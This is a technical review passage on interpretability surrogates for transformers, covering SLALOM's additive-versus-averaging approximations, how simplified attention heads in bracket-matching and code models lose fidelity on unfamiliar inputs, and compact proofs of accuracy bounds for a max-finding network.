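Leemann and colleagues propose approximating a transformer with the softmax-linked additive log-odds model (SLALOM), a formula with two numbers per word. They argue that a sum is the wrong form for such an approximation.

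### Why attention averages instead of adding

A classifier's log odds are $\ln(p_{\text{pos}}/p_{\text{neg}})$, where $p_{\text{pos}}$ and $p_{\text{neg}}$ are the probabilities it assigns to the positive and negative classes. If the log odds were a sum of word weights and "perfect" had a weight of 1.5, each additional "perfect" would raise them by 1.5.

If the input is one word repeated $k$ times and the network has no position embeddings, every position has the same query, key and value $v$. The softmax gives each position a weight of $1/k$, so the head outputs $k\times\tfrac1k v=v$, whatever $k$ is. The next layer again receives identical vectors, so the same holds for any number of layers and heads. A causal mask makes no difference, because position $i$ then averages $i$ identical values. Leemann and colleagues conclude that such a network cannot represent a sum of word scores, even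 one whose weights depend on position, unless the function is constant or depends only on the first token. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) similarly points out that, without position information, writing a text twice in a row doubles every count but leaves the output of an attention layer unchanged.

Real classifiers do have position embeddings, from which the network could compute the length of the text. Leemann and colleagues reply that the feed-forward layer would have to undo the softmax for every possible sequence, which is far too many for a network of BERT's size. This overstates the difficulty, because a sum is the average times the number of words, so the network needs only the length and one multiplication. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a small one-layer transformer can count exactly at any given length if its vectors have at least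 as many entries as the vocabulary has words. For larger vocabularies, their construction needs a feed-forward layer whose width grows in proportion to the length of the text.

BERT also places a special token at the start of every text and reads the classification from that position. The proof treats this token as an ordinary word, but a fixed start token lets an attention head approximately add the words' values. Suppose the token has value zero and an attention score of 10, while every word has a score of 0. With $n$ words, the head's output is the sum of their values divided by $e^{10}+n$. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, the divisor changes by only 0.13% between 1 word and 30, so the output is almost exactly proportional to the sum. *Contextual Counting* (2024) describes a trained transformer that counts in a related way, using a head that divides its attention between a start token and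 the tokens it is counting. The proof therefore does not settle what real classifiers can do, and the experiments matter more.

### What transformers learn from additive data

Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and $-1.5$ for "worst". The texts had 15 words on average and at most 30. Each text's label was random, with log odds equal to the sum of its words' weights. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) with 1 to 12 layers on these texts, then tested them on "perfect" repeated more and more times. Each repetition should have raised the log odds by 1.5. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, whereas those of small fully connected networks roughly followed the correct straight line.

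A shorter example shows why position-dependent weights do not help. A four-layer BERT gave log odds of 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", so an additive formula must give "perfect" a weight of zero in second position. BERT gave $-2.6$ for "worst", so the formula must also give $-2.6$ for "worst perfect". BERT gave 0.0, close to the average of the two words' log odds.

Long runs of "perfect" are an extreme test, since the word makes up only a twentieth of the training text. A linear formula matches the transformers much better on random texts like those in training. When Leemann and colleagues fitted one to the transformers' outputs on such texts, its mean squared error was between 0.20 and 0.51, depending on the model. The true log odds have a variance of about 5.6, so if the transformers' outputs vary about as much, the formula leaves only 4% to 9% of the variation unexplained.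 This is probably because most of the texts have between 10 and 20 words, and when lengths are this similar, 15 times the average word score is close to the sum. The networks could therefore do well in training by averaging the scores, without learning to add them.

SLALOM's error was lower for all twelve models, between 0.07 and 0.28. The improvement ranged from 11% for a two-layer GPT-2 to 72% for a one-layer BERT. The additive formula with position-dependent weights had the largest error, but this is weak evidence about additive formulas in general. The formula contains the linear one as a special case, so its larger error must come from the fitting procedure, which shrinks weights toward zero.

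### Values and importances

SLALOM gives each token $\tau$ a value $v(\tau)$, which is the direction and strength of its push on the prediction, and an importance $s(\tau)$, which determines how much weight it draws from the other tokens. The log odds for a text $t$ are the weighted average of the values:

$$F(t)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i)\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

The formula is a single attention head in which a word's attention score does not depend on the query word. For example, "good" might have value 2 and importance 1, and "film" might have 0 for both.

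| Text | Weight on "good" | SLALOM | Additive formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| "good film" | $e/(e+1)=0.73$ | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| "good good film" | $2e/(2e+1)=0.84$ | 1.69 | 2.92 |

The additive formula here gives "good" a weight of 1.46 so that it agrees with SLALOM on "good film". A second "good" doubles the additive score and raises the probability of a positive review from 81% to 95%. In SLALOM, the probability rises only to 84%, and the score cannot exceed 2 however often "good" is repeated. Although "film" has a value of zero in SLALOM, adding it to "good" lowers the score from 2.00 to 1.46 because it takes weight away from "good".

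The extra number per word has a limited effect. The denominator of $\alpha_i$ is always positive, so $F$ has the same sign as the plain sum $\sum_i e^{s(t_i)}v(t_i)$. SLALOM therefore always picks the same class as a linear formula with weights $e^{s}v$. The softmax normalization changes the prediction's confidence but never its class. SLALOM thus cannot beat the best linear formula in match accuracy, and any advantage must be in the log odds.

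### Four requirements

Leemann and colleagues ask four things of a surrogate:

- Interpretability: a person can understand its parameters.
- Learnability: common transformers can easily represent functions of its form.
- Recovery: if the classifier already has the surrogate's form, fitting returns the classifier's own parameters.
- Efficiency: fitting remains affordable for large models.

The argument for learnability uses a constructed transformer that computes SLALOM exactly. Each embedding stores the word's importance and value in two of its entries. The keys and queries make the attention score equal the importance, and the head copies the value. This shows that transformers can compute SLALOM but leaves open whether trained classifiers do.

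Recovery matters most when someone uses a trained model to learn about the data, as in drug discovery. On the additive data, each "perfect" should get a score of 1.5. SHAP scores came close to this for a fully connected network, but for BERT and GPT-2 they were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. For a classifier that really is a SLALOM, the parameters can be worked out exactly. In the film example this takes three queries:

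1. "Good" alone gets all the weight, so the output, 2, is its value.
2. "Film" alone gives 0, which is its value.
3. "Good film" gives 1.46, so the weight on "good" is $1.46/2=0.73$. The difference in importance is $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or 1.

Adding the same number to every importance leaves the weights unchanged, so only differences in importance can be recovered, and a convention fixes the sum of the importances. A vocabulary of $V$ words takes $2V-1$ queries. If two paired words have the same value, the third step fails, and one of them has to be paired with a different word.

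Leemann and colleagues also tested recovery on transformers trained on data from a SLALOM with known parameters. When they fitted a new SLALOM to the transformers' outputs, the mean squared error of the recovered parameters was below 0.02 for every model. Recovery is not guaranteed for classifiers of another form. Fitting still produces two numbers per word, but they are only an approximation and can depend on the queries used.

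The three-step method is numerically unstable, because it divides by differences between values that may be tiny. In practice, Leemann and colleagues fit SLALOM separately to each text they want to explain, usually with 5,000 queries. They offer two versions:

- SLALOM-eff queries the classifier with random pairs of tokens from the text and adjusts values and importances by gradient descent. Such short inputs make it fast.
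- SLALOM-fidel deletes up to five random tokens from the full text. It then alternates between finding the best values for fixed importances, an ordinary least-squares problem, and the best importances for fixed values.

### Fidelity on film and restaurant reviews

For tests on real text, Leemann and colleagues trained two-layer versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on IMDB film reviews and six-layer versions on Yelp restaurant reviews. To measure fidelity, they removed up to ten random tokens from a text and compared each method's predicted change in log odds with the actual change. SLALOM-fidel's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, LRP. LIME, SHAP and the other linear methods had errors close to LRP's.

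Some of this gain may come from the fitting data, since SLALOM-fidel learns from small deletions much like those in the test, whereas LRP uses no deletions. Comparing SLALOM-fidel with a linear formula fitted to the same deletions would show how much the softmax contributes. SHAP is also a weak baseline on this kind of measure. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a directly fitted linear formula as its baseline instead, because SHAP can predict a model's outputs on masked text less accurately than a constant would.

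Leemann and colleagues also ran standard tests of whether a method ranks words correctly. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring words first, and a higher result means the prediction falls faster. The insertion test adds them first, and a lower result is better. The table shows averages over the three models, along with the time needed to explain one text.

| Method | Insertion, IMDB | Deletion, IMDB | Deletion, Yelp | Seconds |
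|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.032 | 0.866 | 0.687 | 3.77 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.049 | 0.852 | 0.801 | 2.03 |
| SHAP | 0.032 | 0.868 | 0.854 | 11.56 |
| LIME | 0.094 | 0.731 | 0.663 | 3.93 |
| LRP | 0.041 | 0.850 | 0.788 | 0.02 |

SHAP does at least as well as SLALOM in all three tests but takes three to six times as long. On Yelp, SLALOM-fidel does much worse than SLALOM-eff, so the version built to predict accurately after small deletions is not always better at identifying the most important words.

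The ranking tests need one score per word, and SLALOM's entries in the table use $e^{s}v$. Leemann and colleagues say this is proportional to the slope of $F$ when a word is gradually removed. But the slope is $\alpha_i\,(v(t_i)-F(t))$, which is not proportional to $e^{s}v$ because $F(t)$ is subtracted. In "good film", the slope is 0.39 for "good" and $-0.39$ for "film", while $e^{s}v$ gives "film" a score of zero and so misses that it dilutes the effect of "good". The simpler score does correctly describe how a word contributes to the choice of class.

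### Whether the two labels fit

Values and importances should agree with different outside evidence if they mean different things. Leemann and colleagues compared both with word scores based on how often each word occurs in positive and negative reviews. The average rank correlation was 0.64 for values and 0.34 for importances, which supports interpreting a word's value as its direction, positive or negative.

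The evidence for importance is weaker. In the Yelp data, human annotators marked the words that mattered for the rating. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, importances averaged 0.724 at predicting these marks and values averaged 0.716. For BLOOM, a language model with 7.1 billion parameters, values did better, at 0.739 against 0.712. Since the annotations come from people, even a clear lead for importances would not show that these words get more attention inside the network.

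Good ranking results do not show that a classifier works like SLALOM either. Leemann and colleagues applied SLALOM-eff to a feed-forward network that classifies reviews by word frequencies and has no attention. SLALOM-eff's scores beat those of LIME and SHAP in the insertion and deletion tests.

A case study gives more direct evidence that the fitted numbers can predict a classifier's behavior. Leemann and colleagues looked for words with high importance and strongly negative values in a BERT model trained on IMDB. They found several that are not obviously negative, including "somehow", "probably" and "surprised". Four small edits to a positive review, such as adding some of these words, changed its classification to negative but left the review's content essentially the same.

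### Word order and interactions

SLALOM gives the same score to any two texts that contain the same words, so it cannot distinguish "the sequel is better than the original" from "the original is better than the sequel". Fitting it separately to each text helps somewhat. SLALOM-fidel deletes words but keeps the rest in order, so "good" after "not" can get a different value than it gets in another review.

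Even then, SLALOM cannot represent some interactions. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a classifier scores it as positive both in full and without "never" and "fails", but as negative if only one of those words is missing. Let $r$ be the sum of $e^{s}v$ over the other words, and let $a$ and $b$ be the terms for "never" and "fails". To match the classifier on the three shorter versions, SLALOM needs $r>0$, $r+a<0$ and $r+b<0$. Both $a$ and $b$ are then below $-r$, so $r+a+b$ is negative and SLALOM gets the full sentence wrong, whatever numbers it uses.

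Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases, clauses or sentences, and recommend it only for models with attention-like behavior. They note that all their experiments used unmodified models with position embeddings. They also extend their proof to several layers and report that SLALOM beats additive formulas at every depth they tried, but its own error tends to grow with depth. Its error for BERT was 0.07 with one layer, 0.24 with six and 0.19 with twelve on the additive data, which contain no word order or interactions to learn. The IMDB results come from two-layer models, so they provide little evidence about what deeper networks build up over many layers.

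A surrogate can represent interactions between words by giving sets of words their own coefficients. Kang and colleagues found a way to identify the sets that matter without trying every combination. In long texts, their formula reconstructed model outputs up to 20% more faithfully than single-word methods. Butler and colleagues reached the same fidelity with about a tenth as many queries. On IMDB reviews of 256 to 512 words, classified by DistilBERT, their linear baseline stopped gaining fidelity as they added queries, while the interaction formula kept improving. Neither paper compares its method with SLALOM, and both test on masks that hide about half of the text, a much larger change than removing ten tokens.

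Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients per text were enough for their interaction formula. SLALOM needs two numbers for each distinct word, or several hundred for a review of that length, so the interaction formula is not necessarily longer. But it is harder to read, because many of its coefficients describe combinations of words, and each word's effect is spread over all the sets that contain it.

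## Surrogates of a bracket-matching transformer on unfamiliar inputs

The fidelity tests for SLALOM used film and restaurant reviews like those the classifiers had learned from. But people often want a surrogate to predict what a network will do with inputs nobody has tried. Friedman and colleagues tested whether simplified networks could make such predictions. Their main task has exact rules, so they could control how the test inputs differed from the training data.

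### The task and the original model

The network reads strings of brackets such as `([]{})` and predicts the next bracket at each position. There are 20 bracket types, and a closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The nesting depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, and it never exceeds 10 in the 200,000 training strings.

Friedman and colleagues scored only closing brackets whose matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. They excluded opening brackets because a string can often continue with one of any type, so the type can't be predicted. The network has two layers with one attention head each, and they trained it from three random starting points.

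Each test set has 20,000 strings:

- Seen structures: the pattern of opening and closing brackets occurred in training, but with other bracket types. For example, `([])` and `{()}` have the same structure. These strings have at most 30 tokens.
- Unseen structures: the pattern is new, but the depth stays within 10. One set has strings of up to 32 tokens and another has longer ones.
- Greater depth: the nesting goes beyond the training limit, to as much as 20.

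The original network was perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on unseen ones and about 75% accurate at greater depth.

Its internals resemble an algorithm that Yao and colleagues had written by hand in 2021. After reading `([]{}`, the algorithm finds the next closing bracket as follows:

1. The first attention head averages over all tokens so far, counting each opening bracket as $+1$ and each closing bracket as $-1$. The result is $1/5$.
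2. The feed-forward layer turns this into a vector that stands for the current depth, which is 1.
3. The second attention head looks for the most recent opening bracket with the same depth. The brackets `[` and `{` have depth 2, so it attends to `(`, and the network predicts `)`.

In the trained network's second head, the direction of the keys and queries mostly encodes depth, and their length encodes position. Another component encodes whether the depth is odd or even. The network does not match the algorithm exactly. The first head gives extra weight to the start of the string, and its values also encode position and bracket type, which the algorithm does not need to compute depth.

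### Three simplifications of the second attention head

Friedman and colleagues simplified how the second head computes its attention pattern and left the rest of the network running, so each simplification is a substitution test.

**Low-rank projection.** Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions that account for most of the squared length of a set of vectors. The first singular vector captures as much as any single direction can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. If the columns of $V_r$ are the first $r$ singular vectors of the keys and queries, the simplified head uses

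$$\tilde q_i=V_rV_r^{\top}q_i\qquad \tilde k_j=V_rV_r^{\top}k_j$$

With $r$ equal to two or three, a person can plot the vectors and see what they encode.

**Clustering.** The k-means algorithm sorts the keys and the queries separately into groups of similar vectors. The head then replaces each vector with the center of its nearest group. With 16 groups of keys and 16 of queries, most query groups correspond roughly to one depth, and the nearest key group usually has the same depth. A reader can therefore treat the head as a list of cases, such as "a query at depth 3 attends to keys at depth 3".

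**One-position attention** puts all of the head's weight on the position with the highest score. Unlike the other two simplifications, it needs no sample of training strings. It fits the interpretation that the head picks out the last unmatched opening bracket.

To compare the attention patterns, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a row of weights $p$ in the original and $q$ in the simplified network, with $m=(p+q)/2$, it is

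$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two attention rows is zero when they are identical and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ or about 0.69, when they attend to entirely different positions. If the original weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the simplified head puts all its weight on the first position, the divergence is 0.12. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when the simplified row contains zeros.

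The other measure, "same prediction", is how often the simplified network's final answer matches the original's. It can stay high even when the attention pattern changes, because a simplified head that attends to the wrong bracket still leads to the right answer if that bracket happens to have the right type. If all types are equally common, this happens in about one in 20 of the cases where the head attends to the wrong bracket.

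### Close agreement on familiar structures only

| Test set | Original model | Four-dimensional projection | One-position attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Perfect | Nearly 100% same predictions | Close match |
| Unseen structures | Nearly perfect | Agreement falls considerably | Close match |
| Greater depth | About 75% accurate | Agreement falls | Slightly more accurate than the original |

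On seen structures, projecting onto four of the 32 dimensions was enough for almost complete agreement with the original. On unseen structures, the original still succeeded but the projected version often did not, so the surrogate underestimated how well the network generalizes. Clustering produced a similar gap. Someone who tested only seen structures would miss these gaps and could conclude that four numbers per bracket explain what the head attends to.

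Testing on new random strings from the training distribution would have revealed part of the gap. Three pairs of brackets have only 5 possible structures, but ten pairs have 16,796, so long random strings almost never repeat a structure from training. The strings with seen structures are therefore much shorter than typical training strings. When Friedman and colleagues drew new strings from the training distribution, the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with unseen structures, so the "in-distribution" test set was unusually easy. Random strings from the training distribution would not have revealed the gap on more deeply nested strings, because that distribution contains none.

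One-position attention makes the opposite error at greater depth, overestimating the network's accuracy. Its advantage over the original was largest at high depths and in cases where the original head already gave the correct bracket its highest score. In those cases the original head also gives weight to other brackets, whose values interfere with the answer. One-position attention removes that extra weight and so avoids the interference.

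Softmax attention is prone to this on longer inputs, as in Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if attention scores are bounded, the weight on each item shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of items $n$ grows. Length may not be the only reason here, since the network's keys and queries also separate the deeper levels less clearly.

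### What the simplified heads lose

Friedman and colleagues compared the original network's errors at greater depth with those of an eight-dimensional projection. Their errors were broadly similar, but the projection did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still generalized. In cases that the original got wrong, the original and projected heads both tended to attend to brackets two levels too high or too low at shallower depths, but they made different mistakes beyond depth 10. For queries deeper than 15 in another training run, the projected head was more likely to choose a bracket four levels too shallow.

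The errors are multiples of two because each bracket changes the depth by exactly one. Depth alternates between odd and even, so an opening bracket at the right depth is always an even number of positions from the query. This odd-even signal is prominent in the keys and queries, so the simplification preserves it but blurs finer differences, such as that between depths 4 and 6. On shorter strings with unseen structures, the simplified head's selected position also tended to differ from the original's by a multiple of two. The surrogate captures the head's use of odd and even depth but misses some of the precision that the network needs for harder strings.

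One possible cause is that the singular vectors and clusters were fitted only to strings no deeper than 10, so they may omit directions that the network uses only for greater depths. Fitting them to deeper strings as well might help, but not with the unseen structures if the fitting strings already resemble the test strings and the projection discards information that matters for both.

That can happen because SVD keeps the largest components of the network's activity, which may not be the ones its output depends on. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report one easy and one hard property of its input, both with perfect accuracy on new data. The easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the network's last internal layer, and the hard one for about 5%. Similarly, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity,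 learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that keeping two principal components preserved the easy property perfectly, but accuracy on the hard property stayed at chance with fewer than four.

The problem can be much larger in a language model. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) projected GPT-2's residual stream onto its highest-variance directions in several middle layers. Keeping 64 of 768 dimensions preserved about 99% of the variance, but the model's perplexity was 524. With 256 dimensions and about 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was still 145. A high percentage of explained variance is therefore poor evidence that a surrogate will behave like its original, even on the same type of input.

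### Unseen programming languages

Friedman and colleagues repeated the low-rank experiment on networks that predict the next character of computer code. The networks had four layers with four heads each and were trained on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. The test sets contained new Java functions, Java functions with deeper nesting, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go.

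They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the network's prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original network predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher for Java than for the unseen languages. The difference was statistically significant at every number of dimensions they tested, even with only three training runs ($p\le0.005$).

Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear overall gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next, so the network depends less on any one head. In an additional test on closing brackets, they assigned bracket types at random and added more types, which makes such clues less useful. The gap grew somewhat, which fits their explanation.

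The gap also depended on what the network had to predict: it was small for spaces and Java keywords, which can often be predicted from nearby characters, but larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function. Friedman and colleagues call these latter predictions more "algorithmic". To copy a name, for example, the network has to find one particular earlier position and read what comes next, and a slightly wrong attention pattern can retrieve the wrong character.

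Most of the disagreement on repeated names came from simplifying a single head, which appears to work as an induction head. Reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on the characters in these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unseen language. The 16-dimensional version was a poor surrogate for copying even in Java, and it was worse in other languages.

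Unfamiliar inputs do not always make a surrogate less faithful. Friedman and colleagues also trained transformers on SCAN, an artificial task of translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. When the test combined the verb "jump" with other words in new ways, the simplified heads were no less faithful than on familiar inputs. Earlier work had found that networks that succeed on this test represent "jump" much like other verbs, so simplifications fitted to those verbs should work for "jump" too. On longer sequences, the simplified heads were slightly but consistently less faithful.

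The networks are small, and the experiments simplify only one head at a time. Simplifying several heads together could widen the gap, because errors in one head would change the inputs to the next.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to judge whether strings with one type of bracket are valid. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify all of them correctly by checking the nesting or by counting. The way a network classifies strings such as `)(`, which have equal numbers in an invalid order, shows which rule it learned.

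One experiment replaced the attention pattern of every head with equal weights on all earlier tokens. This can be seen as a very crude surrogate, although it has been proven that uniform attention can be enough for bracket matching. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on strings like `)(` changed substantially, rising in some networks and falling in others. Some networks had heads that consistently attended to places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, and these networks got worse at rejecting invalid strings. Others had heads that attended to such places only when the string also ended with too many closing brackets, and these networks improved. Across networks, the effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of just 0.24.

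A description of a head can also stop being true when the inputs change. Of the heads that followed the conditional pattern on familiar strings, 25% switched to attending to the violations on unfamiliar ones, even though those strings ended with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. However, networks with at least one head that tracked nesting on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones, including networks where that head interfered with the rule. The presence of such a head can therefore help to predict a network's behavior, even when it doesn't explain how the network produces that behavior.

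Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested circuits in larger language models in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. A circuit is a small set of internal connections that reproduces a behavior when the rest are ablated. They found circuits for different versions of the same task, such as sentences with two or three names, and tested each circuit on the other version. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. One task lists objects in boxes and asks what one of the boxes contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, the circuit for the first object recovered 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on that object and 27% on the eighth.

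Fitting a surrogate to more varied inputs can raise such scores without showing that the model uses a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mixture of addition and box questions, and the circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found separately for each task scored 0.92 on addition and 0.60 on boxes, but each failed on the other task. Most connections in the mixed circuit also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits, so the mixed circuit probably combined two mechanisms.

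Similar problems affect sparse autoencoder features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a feature whose AUC on one classification task fell from 0.99 on familiar data to 0.64 on unfamiliar data. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a negative one, so 0.5 is chance. However, the simplification doesn't necessarily cause such a drop. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studied whether internal signals can identify answerable questions. Autoencoder features transferred inconsistently between datasets, but classifiers trained directly on the residual stream also varied widely.

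The evidence is more encouraging for internal quantities that researchers have checked by intervention. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) located variables that a language model uses to solve tasks such as deciding whether an item's price lies between two limits. They then changed the inputs, for example by replacing dollar signs with lira signs, and used the variables to predict whether the model's answers would be correct. Their best method improved average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. A surrogate has the harder task of predicting the answer itself, but the result suggests that a component is more likely to remain useful on new inputs if researchers have checked its causal role.

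### Choosing test inputs for a surrogate

A good test changes the inputs so that the proposed mechanism should still work but simpler alternatives should fail. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI, recommends such controlled shifts. For the bracket head, new structures and greater depths can distinguish exact depth matching from a rough match based on odd and even levels. Tests should vary structure, length and depth separately where possible, because success on one is weak evidence of success on the others. For example, one-position attention passed on unseen structures but failed on greater depth.

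Results also need to be broken down by type of prediction, because an average over all characters could easily hide the failure of a copying mechanism. If repeated names made up 10% of the characters in a program, a fall in agreement from 75% to 61% on those characters would lower overall agreement by only 1.4 percentage points.

What a fidelity test shows also depends on whether its inputs are new to the network or to the surrogate. Huang and colleagues extract RASP programs from trained networks, including one for brackets nested up to four deep. They trained the networks on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens, then fitted the programs and measured match accuracy on inputs of up to 150 tokens. The test therefore includes lengths that were new to the network, but none beyond those used to fit the programs.

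Tests on unfamiliar inputs also need an ablation control. Hayes and colleagues fitted their programs to simple stories, then tested them on six question-answering benchmarks. They could replace 30–40% of the heads without a significant loss. But deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama.

A faithful surrogate also has to reproduce the original's mistakes, so the test should include inputs that the original gets wrong. The main code-completion results count only cases that the original gets right, so they can show where the surrogate understates the original's abilities but not where it misses the original's failures. In a supplementary analysis of characters that the original got wrong, Friedman and colleagues found lower agreement overall, although the gap between Java and the other languages was generally smaller.

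Both kinds of error matter when someone uses a surrogate to judge whether a model is safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats the fidelity of surrogates as an open problem. It asks whether finding no circuits for deception in a surrogate would justify calling the original model safe. If the surrogate omits a weakly represented mechanism that matters only on unusual inputs, a search of the surrogate would not find it.

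## Proving accuracy bounds for a transformer that finds the largest number

Friedman and colleagues' bracket network shows that a surrogate can match a network on one set of inputs but not on another. If a network is small enough, researchers can prove claims about its behavior on every possible input instead of choosing which inputs to test. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an explanation of a network by the proofs it makes possible. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a lower bound on the network's accuracy, and that bound should be close to the true accuracy.

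The theorem to prove always has the same form:

$$\Pr_{t}\left[\text{the network answers } t \text{ correctly}\right]\ \ge\ b$$

Here $t$ is an input drawn at random from all possible inputs, and $b$ is the guaranteed accuracy. The proof consists of a program, which computes $b$ from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument that $b$ never exceeds the true accuracy for any weights. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the program.

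A wrong explanation cannot produce a false guarantee. It leads to a program that returns a low accuracy bound, often a vacuous one close to 0%. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy, but this takes a great deal of computation and doesn't explain how the network works. An explanation is useful if it gives a good bound with much less computation.

### Attending to large numbers and copying them

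Gross and colleagues trained transformers to read $K$ numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. In the main experiments $K$ is 4, so there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The transformers have one layer with one attention head, use vectors with 32 entries, and have no feed-forward layer or normalization. Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all inputs. The 151 networks, each trained from a different random seed, had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

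The network predicts from the last position, so let $q$ be the last number in the sequence. Apart from two small terms for position, the logit of each possible answer $w$ is

$$\ell_w=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\,C(t_i,w)+D(q,w) $$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are the softmax of the scores $S(q,t_i)$, where $S(q,t)$ is the attention score of the number $t$. $C(t,w)$ is what attending to $t$ adds to the logit of $w$, and $D(q,w)$ is the contribution that bypasses the head. $S$, $C$ and $D$ are 64 × 64 tables obtained by multiplying the network's weight matrices.

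The readable account has one statement for each table. $S$ hardly depends on $q$ and rises steadily with $t$, so the head attends most to the largest number. $C$ is largest where $w=t$, so the head copies the number it attends to. $D$ is small enough to ignore.

On average, $S$ rises by 1.24 from one number to the next, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. For the sequence 47, 50, 48, 49, the head puts 71% of its attention on 50, 21% on 49, 6% on 48 and 2% on 47. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only about one random sequence in 7,000 has a maximum that small. Position matters very little. When Gross and colleagues set its effect on the attention scores to zero, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%.

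### Reducing the number of cases

The brute-force proof runs all 16.8 million sequences. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose $m$ is the largest number in a sequence and $w$ is some wrong answer. Leaving position aside, the softmax's denominator is positive, so $\ell_w-\ell_m$ has the same sign as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{S(q,t_i)}\Bigl[C(t_i,w)-C(t_i,m)+D(q,w)-D(q,m)\Bigr]$$

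With $q$, $m$ and $w$ fixed, each position adds a term that depends only on its own number. One of the smaller numbers has the largest term, and replacing the other smaller numbers (except the last one, $q$) with copies of it can only move the output toward the wrong answer. If the network gets this simplified sequence right, it also gets the original right. The program therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It accounts for the effects of position by assuming the least favorable order.

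For example, take four-digit sequences that end in 3 and contain exactly one 7, which is the largest digit. The 7 can be in any of three places and the two remaining digits can each be anything from 0 to 6, so there are $3\times7\times7=147$ such sequences. The program checks seven cases, in which the two remaining digits are both 0, both 1, and so on up to both 6. If all seven pass, it counts all 147 sequences as correct. If only the case with two 6s fails, it counts $3\times6\times6=108$ as correct and the other 39 as errors, even if the network gets most of those 39 right.

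Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic, because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Their sub-cubic proofs also avoid checking each possible third number. They group together all numbers that are at least some gap $g$ below the largest and assume the worst about the whole group. A case is then defined by the largest number, the last number and how many of the numbers are smaller than the largest. Counting the cases in the two algorithms gives:

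| Vocabulary | $K$ | All sequences | Cubic cases | Sub-cubic cases, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10,000 | 760 | 172 |
| 64 | 4 | 16,777,216 | 178,816 | 6,301 |
| 64 | 20 | about $1.3\times10^{36}$ | 1,576,576 | 39,565 |

Finding good values for the gaps can take longer than running the model on every sequence. This search time doesn't count toward the proof's length, because the proof only involves checking that the chosen gaps work.

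### A structured part and a bounded remainder

With so few cases, computing the tables becomes a major part of the cost. The attention scores are the easiest to simplify, since the account describes them with little more than one number for each $t$. Gross and colleagues write the unscaled scores, before the division by $\sqrt{32}$, as

$$\sqrt{32}\;S(q,t)=a(q)\,b(t)+R(q,t)$$

where $a$ is nearly constant, $b$ rises with $t$, and $R$ is whatever is left over. The structured part $a(q)\,b(t)$ is by far the largest component of the table. Its singular value, which measures its size, is about 7,800, while that of the next largest component is about 13.

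The proof cannot simply drop $R$. If no two entries in the same row of $R$ differ by more than $\varepsilon$, then

$$\sqrt{32}\,\bigl[S(q,m)-S(q,t)\bigr]\ \ge\ a(q)\,\bigl[b(m)-b(t)\bigr]-\varepsilon$$

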